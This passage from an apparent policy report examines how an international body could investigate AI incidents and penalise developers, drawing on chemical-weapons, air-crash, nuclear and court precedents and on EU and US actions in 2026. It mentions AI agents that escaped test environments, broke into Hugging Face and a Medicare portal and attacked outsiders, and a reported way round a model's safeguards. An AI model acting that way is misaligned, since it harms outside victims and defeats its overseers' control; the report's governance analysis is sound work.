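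By October 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State for two. The deadliest was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Impurities in the sarin matched a sample taken before the attack from the stockpile that Syria had given up, which helped to identify the attacker.

Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and could not be sure who had handled the samples. These were real weaknesses, though the town was dangerous to visit. Russia also vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate of the Joint Investigative Mechanism between 24 October and 17 November 2017, and the body closed. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions based on its earlier reports. The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on the town, without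 waiting for a ruling.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Its Investigation and Identification Team has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. No country could veto these findings, but the team had to work without access to Syria. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW.

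### Air accidents and flight MH17

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing further accidents the sole purpose of accident investigations. Investigators look for causes and leave courts and regulators to decide separately whether anyone was at fault. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, because crews might otherwise stop speaking openly.

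International investigation of air crashes works best when everyone involved wants to avoid another crash. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, Soviet searchers secretly recovered the flight recorders, and other countries did not receive them until after Yeltsin took power. States responded to the shooting by adding Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, which requires them not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

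On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Ukraine delegated the accident investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, which identified the weapon as a Buk missile but did not say who fired it. A separate criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian brigade. Russia denied involvement and in 2015 vetoed a proposed international tribunal. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* recounts that a Dutch court sentenced three men to life in prison in 2022 and acquitted a fourth for lack of evidence. Russia refuses to extradite the convicted men, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

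Australia and the Netherlands also took the case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose Council of 36 states can decide disputes between members. On 12 May 2025, a "clear majority" of the Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis (UK Government, *MH17*, 2025). According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of such a dispute. The two countries then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparations (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025).

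Under the treaty rules set out in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the parties to a dispute may not vote and nobody has a veto, but an appeal suspends a ruling of this kind. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. If it loses and still does not comply, the penalty is losing its votes in ICAO.

According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's main argument is that the convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the Council had no authority to decide. ASIL reports that Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a country should not be able to suspend its obligations by starting a war. But he doubts that this argument can settle the MH17 case, because no authoritative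 body has ruled that Russia committed aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that the International Court of Justice must also decide how closely to re-examine the Council's use of evidence, which it has never done in such a case. Russia's foreign ministry complains that the Council's members are government representatives, not judges, and that they relied on investigations by interested countries. The complaint has some force, since the states that brought the case could not vote but their allies could. It is less persuasive because Russia had vetoed a tribunal and, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*, stopped taking part in the Council's proceedings in 2024.

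Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026. In November its foreign ministry said the ruling was frozen and the Court was considering the merits, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). More than twelve years after the attack, no international ruling has made Russia pay reparations.

### Designing a body that suspects cannot block

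The table compares the answers to the four questions. The Baruch Plan's row describes what Baruch proposed, since nobody put the plan into effect.

| Regime | Who found the facts | Who ruled | Who punished | Who could block the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Authority | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody by veto |
| IAEA | Its inspectors, helped by members' intelligence | The Board of Governors, by majority | The Security Council | A permanent member, but only at the punishment stage |
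| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody, unless the Security Council orders an investigation | The Security Council | The Security Council | A permanent member, at every stage |
| The JIM in Syria | The JIM | The JIM named those responsible | Nobody, after vetoes; the United States acted alone | A permanent member, including by ending the JIM |
| OPCW's own team | The team, without access to Syria | The team named those responsible | OPCW members, by suspending voting rights | No single country, except for Security Council sanctions |
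| ICAO on MH17 | Dutch-led investigations | The ICAO Council, by majority | Nobody so far | No single country, but an appeal suspends the ruling |

A veto over the investigation does more damage than a veto over punishment. China's opposition to sanctions left the IAEA's finding against North Korea intact, and governments could act on it later, but Russia's vetoes ended the JIM's work. An AI investigator should therefore have a permanent mandate and secure funding, so that a suspect's government cannot shut it down by blocking its renewal. The OPCW's 2018 vote shows that members can sometimes get around such a veto by majority vote, if the organisation's rules allow it.

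The sarin evidence is a reason to collect reference material before a dispute arises. For AI developers, the published log hashes in the HANSARD design would provide this material. Without it, investigators might have to wait for an insider to talk, as they did after Sverdlovsk.

Investigating causes separately from blame suits most of the incidents of 2026, because there is no sign that the developers wanted their agents to attack outsiders. The OpenAI staff who had dismissed early alerts might speak more openly to investigators who could not use their answers to punish them. A tribunal would then have to rely on logs and other independent evidence, which might make some violations harder to punish, but investigators could still explain how to prevent another incident.

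The Chicago Convention also treats companies more strictly than states. A Council finding that an international airline is breaking the rules normally stays in force during an appeal, and members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. Countries could similarly promise to close their markets to an AI developer that defies a final decision. This threat would be a stronger deterrent than the loss of a vote in an international organisation, although a developer that used its models only internally would have less to lose.

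### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Proposals for governing AI often compare it to nuclear technology, including those for an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. Critics object that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work on AI. They also point out that AI changes quickly, that governments disagree about its dangers, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

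Counting matters most for inspection. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, so inspectors know something is wrong when they find an unexplained loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so there is no loss to find. Inspectors can count chips instead, but Hatz reports that even supporters of this approach admit its limits, since chips are not radioactive and the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent. Plutonium samples can also reveal when it was separated, while a developer can falsify the times in a log that nobody else has sealed.

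Nuclear programmes usually move slowly. Baruch expected up to a year's warning after the seizure of a plant, and the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. An annual inspection could still catch a developer that had neglected containment for months, but someone at the company would have to stop an attack in progress.

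Governments own or license the plants that the IAEA inspects, and can usually answer for all of them. They may know much less about what a private AI developer is doing, so an international inspector could not rely on a government's declaration alone. But a company may be easier to compel than a state, because it depends on courts, suppliers and customers, and its employees can often leave and say what they know.

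Hatz's main reply to the critics is that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. One lesson from the Baruch Plan is that a rival is unlikely to accept rules that preserve the leader's advantage. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not show that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which Hatz includes, comes closer, arguing that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time. His argument supports a limit on computing power more than a duty of containment.

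Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, defended the IAEA as a model in July 2026. He notes that an agency seemed impossible in 1953 because two hostile powers dominated the world, yet it was operating four years later. He believes both sides had concluded that it was better to see what the other was doing. But the agency's safeguards mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never opened their weapons programmes to its inspectors, and relied on satellites and treaties between themselves to watch each other. If an AI agency had the same arrangement, it would inspect developers in most of the world but not necessarily the leading ones in the United States and China.

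## How to rule and impose penalties when responsibility is uncertain

A tribunal will rarely be certain who is responsible for an AI incident, but it would punish innocent developers if it acted on suspicion alone. It therefore needs a standard of proof below certainty, and measures it can take when the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

### How sure a tribunal must be

Suppose a tribunal thinks Birch broke the rules with probability p. Let W now stand for the cost of punishing Birch wrongly, and M for the cost of letting it go if it is guilty. Punishing Birch then costs (1 − p)W on average, and letting it go costs pM. The tribunal should punish when pM is at least (1 − p)W, which means

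p ≥ W/(W + M).

If a wrongful penalty is four times as bad as a missed violation, W is 4, M is 1 and the threshold is 0.80. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, roughly the "balance of probabilities" that English civil courts use. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 0.91.

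In the earlier hospital example, the initial probability that Alder was responsible was 0.82, which would barely pass a threshold of 0.80. It fell to 0.60 once the investigator allowed for imitation, then rose to 0.99 after a match in Alder's logs. If a tribunal had fined Alder on the traces alone, it would have done so only because nobody had considered imitation.

Both costs depend on what the tribunal proposes to do. The values below are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

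| Measure against Alder | W | M | Least probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order it to preserve its logs | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Place an outside monitor in the company for a month | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Suspend one model for two weeks | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Impose a fine | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Exclude it permanently from a market | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

At 0.60, the tribunal could suspend the model while the investigation continued, but it could not yet fine Alder.

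Nobody can measure W and M precisely, and the parties will disagree about them. A government whose hospitals have lost their records will put M very high, and the government that hosts the accused developer will put W very high. The formula also covers only one case at a time, whereas the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that courts should choose a standard by how it changes people's conduct beforehand. A lower standard catches more violators, but it also discourages harmless activity that might look like a violation. A developer could abandon useful security research because the traffic it generates resembles an attack.

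### Evidence that the accused controls

The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its first contentious case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show directly what the Albanian authorities had known, because any proof was in Albania.

The Court ruled in 1949 that controlling a territory does not prove that a state knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But exclusive control can keep a victim from obtaining direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence if the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast for the Court found that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania had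 known about the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

Britain had also alleged that Yugoslav ships laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court did not accept this, because so grave a charge required more certainty than the evidence gave. It never established who laid the mines, but it could still hold Albania responsible because the duty to warn did not depend on who had laid them.

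The same approach would suit cases where only the developer holds its logs. If a tribunal could not prove that Birch's agent attacked the hospital, but could show that Birch's monitoring system had reported agents exceeding their limits two days earlier and that Birch told nobody, it could rule against Birch for failing to warn. This works only if the developers have agreed on a duty to warn and the tribunal has access to the monitoring system, much as the Court needed to send its experts to the coast.

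Later judgments kept the stricter standard for grave charges. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms partly by arguing that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that it did not prove Iran's responsibility. In 2007 the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence before it would find that Serbia had committed genocide in Bosnia. The evidence did not meet that standard, but the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

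A high standard protects states from false accusations of serious wrongs, but it also makes the worst attacks the hardest to attribute. Under the formula, such a standard makes sense only if W grows faster than M as the charge becomes more serious. W probably does grow faster when a wrongful ruling could start a war, but probably not when the only consequence is a fine.

### Acting without certain attribution

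A duty to keep records is comparatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a log exists. If Birch cannot produce its logs for the hours of an intrusion, a tribunal can penalize it for the missing records without deciding whose agent was involved. The tribunal can also draw an *adverse inference*, assuming that the records would have counted against Birch.

Guilty developers will still destroy records if the fine for missing records is lower than the fine they would expect for the attack. Suppose an attack carries a fine of 100 and complete logs would prove it with a probability of 0.9. If the fine for missing logs is 20, a guilty developer saves 70 on average by deleting them. A fine of 90 removes that incentive, but then an honest developer whose disks fail pays nearly as much as an attacker. Copies held outside the company would make accidental loss much rarer. Tribunals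 can also be reluctant to infer guilt from a failure to produce records. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal alone.

*Strict liability* makes a developer pay for the harm its agents cause, even if it was careful. A court would no longer have to decide whether staff had intended an attack or taken reasonable precautions. Gabriel Weil has argued that frontier AI development belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, is sympathetic to strict liability when the aim is compensation, but notes that the activities it covers usually have narrow benefits, so society loses little if some stop. AI has much wider uses, and strict liability could deter careful developers from useful work.

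The larger limitation is that strict liability removes the question of fault but not the question of whose agent caused the harm. American courts have sometimes dealt with that problem too. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken a drug during pregnancy, and nobody could tell which of its many manufacturers had made her pills. California's Supreme Court let the plaintiff recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market share, unless they could show that they had not made the pills. Applied to AI agents, this rule would give every innocent developer a reason to keep good logs, but it would also make a careful developer with many customers pay for most of the harm caused by a careless small one.

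Developers could instead pay into a *shared compensation fund*. The international oil pollution funds do this with contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. They can compensate victims of a spill even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the victims prove that the oil came from a ship. A similar fund could have paid a hospital within weeks while the investigation went on. However, careful developers would share the cost of others' carelessness. If Alder, Birch and Cedar contribute equally and Birch causes damage of 90, Birch pays only 30. The fund could charge more to developers with poor records and recover its money from Birch if investigators later traced the agent, but both remedies require some of the evidence that was missing at the start.

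When an attack may still be under way, *precautionary suspension* can be reasonable even at a low probability that the developer is responsible, because M is so large. But a suspension can hurt an innocent developer as much as a penalty would. A developer may permanently lose customers after two weeks offline, and its rivals have an incentive to raise the alarm. A suspension should therefore expire after a fixed time unless somebody produces better evidence, and a tribunal should hear the developer within days. On Nozick's principle, a developer that turns out to be innocent should also receive compensation.

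*Graduated measures* begin with questions and inspections and become harsher as the evidence improves or violations recur. The thresholds in the table above follow this pattern. Starting with mild measures limits the damage if the first one is a mistake, but a developer may decide they are mild enough to tolerate and continue the violation. Gradual escalation is also too slow if one violation is enough to give a developer a lasting lead, so the tribunal must be able to skip steps in an emergency.

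### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that gains G from cheating complies if the increase in its expected penalty is at least as large, so

(q − f)P ≥ G, or P ≥ G/(q − f).

Here q and f are again the detection and false-alarm rates, and P is the penalty. An honest developer loses fP on average. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for a gain of 100.

| Evidence | q | f | Penalty needed | Average cost to an honest developer |
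|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 0.5 | 0.05 | 222 | 11 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Misses as many violations, but few false alarms | 0.2 | 0.01 | 526 | 5 |

When the evidence is poor, an honest developer expects to lose as much through mistaken penalties as a cheat gains by cheating. If its permitted work earns less than 100, it would do better to leave the agreement or close down. Raising the penalty further would increase that loss. The last row shows that reducing false alarms would help even if the tribunal still missed four out of five violations.

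Heavy fines also make violations harder to prove. A larger fine does more harm when it falls on an innocent developer, so W rises. If W goes from 4 to 20 while M stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The tribunal would then have to acquit some developers on whom it would have imposed the smaller fine, which lowers q, so the fine would have to rise again. Developers facing ruin will also spend more on lawyers and have stronger reasons to destroy logs.

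The law usually limits fines as well. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.05, this deters any violation worth up to €270 million. With the poor evidence, it deters only those worth up to €60 million, and the limit would have to rise from 3% to 13.5% to deter those worth up to €270 million.

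Fines cannot deter a violation when the gain from it is large enough. If a prohibited training run would give Birch control of a market for years, Birch may accept even the largest fine the law allows. The tribunal would then have to deny Birch the gain, by having the model withdrawn or by stopping the run before it finished.

### Who controls the levers

| Lever | Who controls it | What it does well | What it cannot reach |
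|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, through manufacturing and export controls | Slows a developer's growth, including that of a state project | Chips already delivered |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers, and their governments | Can stop work within hours | Developers with their own data centres |
| Market access | Governments of large markets, such as the EU | Costs a foreign developer revenue without its government's help | Models used only inside the company |
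| Licences | The state where the developer operates, or whose technology it uses | Can stop releases or exports at once | Developers outside that state's authority |
| Fines | Courts and regulators with authority over the company or its assets | A court can return the money after a mistake | State projects, and companies with no assets within reach |

An enforcement body is most likely to rely on weak evidence when it uses its fastest measures. A regulator can take two years over a fine, but cutting off a developer's computing power is useful mainly before the investigation ends. A tribunal should therefore consider how easily a measure can be undone when deciding how much evidence to require. A cloud provider can restore service in a day, but the developer may not recover the customers it lost in the meantime.

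Cloud providers that can cut off a developer's service have conflicts of interest. Google sells cloud services and also builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers. If these companies agreed to cut off a rival, the rival could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A ruling from an outside tribunal might give cloud providers some protection, but they would probably also need a legal exemption.

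Any permanent member can veto Security Council sanctions, and no international body controls chips, markets or licences. A common body would have to persuade those who control them to act on its rulings. Governments' actions in 2026 give some idea of how they use these powers on their own.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does the work. The providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission's published text of the Act gives it four main powers:

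1. Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
2. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code.
3. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments first, the Commission can make them binding.
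4. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". It can also fine one that gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a request under Article 93.

The fourth power helps most when attribution is doubtful, because the Commission can punish a company for withholding evidence without proving what the evidence would have shown. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers, which protects rivals' secrets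 but excludes a company's own engineers, who might be best able to spot a mistake in the evidence.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

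Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the disputed question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of an isolated test doesn't fit clearly into either the exempt or the real-world category. If the exemption applies, the EU's powers would not cover many of the incidents of 2026.

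In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. By early December the Commission had apparently taken no action beyond asking questions.

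Using the stronger powers would be politically risky. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price" after it announced a €890 million fine against Google under a different law. A government that expects retaliation may not enforce a ruling even when the evidence is good. The AI Office is also small for the task. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek.

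### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for 18 days. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who work for Anthropic.

Nobody had found that Anthropic had broken a rule. The department used export controls, which let it require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had verbally described a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, largely by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic is an interested party, and the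 government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge who is right.

A short suspension on weak evidence might still have been right if the danger was serious. But the order also cut off Americans' access, which raised W far above what the government's aim required. The government also held no hearing beforehand. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

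Negotiation ended the suspension. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited return and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and releases for the two models. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement. The government obtained promises about future releases, but nobody ruled on whether its original concern was justified. An innocent developer might make the same promises to get its product back, so an outsider can infer little from the agreement about whether the suspension was right.

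The government has since added a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August it declined to publish the framework for those reviews, and critics cited by Nolan (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Developers cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the standard used to make it.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September is at the other extreme. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which is close to a containment rule.

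The one-page accord states no consequences for breach. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares it with the agreements his team negotiated for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. He notes that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

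The accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both pass their audits while following different rules. The accord also does not legally require signers to hire an auditor. Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, and its leaders are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

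Public promises can sometimes gain legal force indirectly. State attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers, and Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under such a law in August. If a signer falsely advertised that its controls met the accord, a state might sue it under a similar law. But the case would rest on what the company told its customers, and the company could again argue over the word "should".

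### Criminal liability for companies

Slabe argues that reporting duties and damages do not express that a company has done wrong. By late August, Hugging Face had partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage and had not sued. This made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim does not sue. A criminal court can also condemn a company publicly, support an order to withdraw a model, and place the company under supervised probation.

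Existing law fits these cases badly because it requires a person with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be difficult to prove.

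Slabe proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm, a fuller version of the option before the Australian government. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain level and that the company had developed and deployed the system, with internal use counting as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe takes this structure from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which puts the burden of proving such precautions on the company because it holds the evidence.

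Requiring the company to prove its defence responds to the same difficulty as the Corfu Channel judgment, but goes further, since the Court had refused to shift the burden of proof. If a company's precautions were as likely to have been adequate as not, its defence would fail and a court would convict it. That is a low standard for a penalty that carries the stigma of a crime. Slabe rejects full strict criminal liability for a related reason: convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries. He expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

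His offence settles only fault. The prosecutor still has to prove whose AI system caused the harm, so the case against Birch could not begin until an investigator had traced the agent. The phrase "developed and deployed" may also exclude cases where one party builds a system and another runs it. In the British tests of July 2026, a government institute was running the Anthropic model that attacked outsiders, so perhaps neither organisation would have committed the offence. A law for AI agents would need to cover operators as well as developers and specify the precautions each must take.

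## Which form the body could take

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to investigate AI developers, rule on their conduct and enforce the rulings. The proposals differ on who must follow the rules, who investigates, who judges, who punishes, who pays and who can block the result. Many leave at least one of these questions unanswered.

### National law with shared standards

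Each government could regulate the developers in its own jurisdiction, and governments could agree on technical standards and exchange incident reports without creating a new body. The United States favours something close to this. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

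The main attraction of using existing law is speed. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could already act under European AI law and the laws against hacking, and that threatening executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct. He is probably right about the delay but too confident about the law. Hacking offences usually require intention or knowledge, which is why a lawyer doubted that anyone could prosecute OpenAI over the Medicare portal.

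Shared incident reports would help even without a common judge. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman asked for accurate and rapid reporting and for secure channels for warnings. For example, a regulator that received Anthropic's report on the break-ins during Irregular's tests could have asked Irregular's other clients within days about their own tests.

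Work on standards has also begun. Biometric Update reports that in July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a group on the identity of AI agents, and that 54 governments backed it. Common formats for identities and logs would make it easier to compare companies' records.

A company may build an agent in one country, host it in a second and sell it in a third, each with its own rules. If the agent then harms someone in a fourth country, that country's regulator may have to ask the company's home government for the logs, and may not get them. Biometric Update adds that governments have not settled whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another.

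### An industry-funded regulator under a government

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA works roughly like this:

1. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join, and the industry pays FINRA's costs.
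2. FINRA writes rules for its members, subject to review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.
3. Its examiners inspect the firms and can demand records and testimony.
4. Its panels hear cases against members, and can fine, suspend or expel them.
5. A member that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA can get a broker's records because a firm that refuses may lose its business. The body Demis Hassabis proposes would not have that power at first. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, including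 foreign models and those with public weights. Most of the body's board members would be independent.

Hassabis also wants the body to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow. This could help developers who would each slow down if the others did. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust lawsuit, but American courts have sometimes protected conduct that the SEC supervises. However, the body's main sanction would be to keep a model off the American market. That could not stop a foreign developer with no American customers, or an American one that used its new model only internally.

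The proposal quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The proposed body would cost taxpayers little. Hassabis hoped it would be running by the end of the year.

Critics object that the developers would be paying their own regulator. Kahn quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although a consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. An AI regulator with fines that small could catch most violations and still deter few.

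Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the form could work if its designers divide up the money and the tasks. AI companies should not fund the writing of standards, but they could pay for shared testing tools. Research institutes and nonprofits with a record of public service would do the testing. Any agreement should tie the companies' funding to access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

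They also want the testers to see models that companies use only internally, which would correct a serious weakness in the 30-day review. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did so while OpenAI was training or testing them, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test result soon goes out of date when the model keeps changing.

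Secrecy would be harder to manage for this body than for FINRA. Its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer and giving classified details only to cleared officials. But they warn that governments tend to classify more and more unless somebody sets limits at the start. If that happened, a developer might be unable to see the evidence against it.

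Bengio told Fortune that he understood why the scheme would begin voluntarily, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory. Amodei prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. An agency would not depend on the companies for money, but it would have to compete with them for staff.

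Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would supervise the new body. The administration's September accord with six companies created no such body and leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

### A coalition led by the United States

Hassabis had suggested a wider version a month earlier, when AI executives joined government leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France. He called for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that companies want common rules partly because such rules are cheaper to follow. It recommends accepting the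 offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody enforces them.

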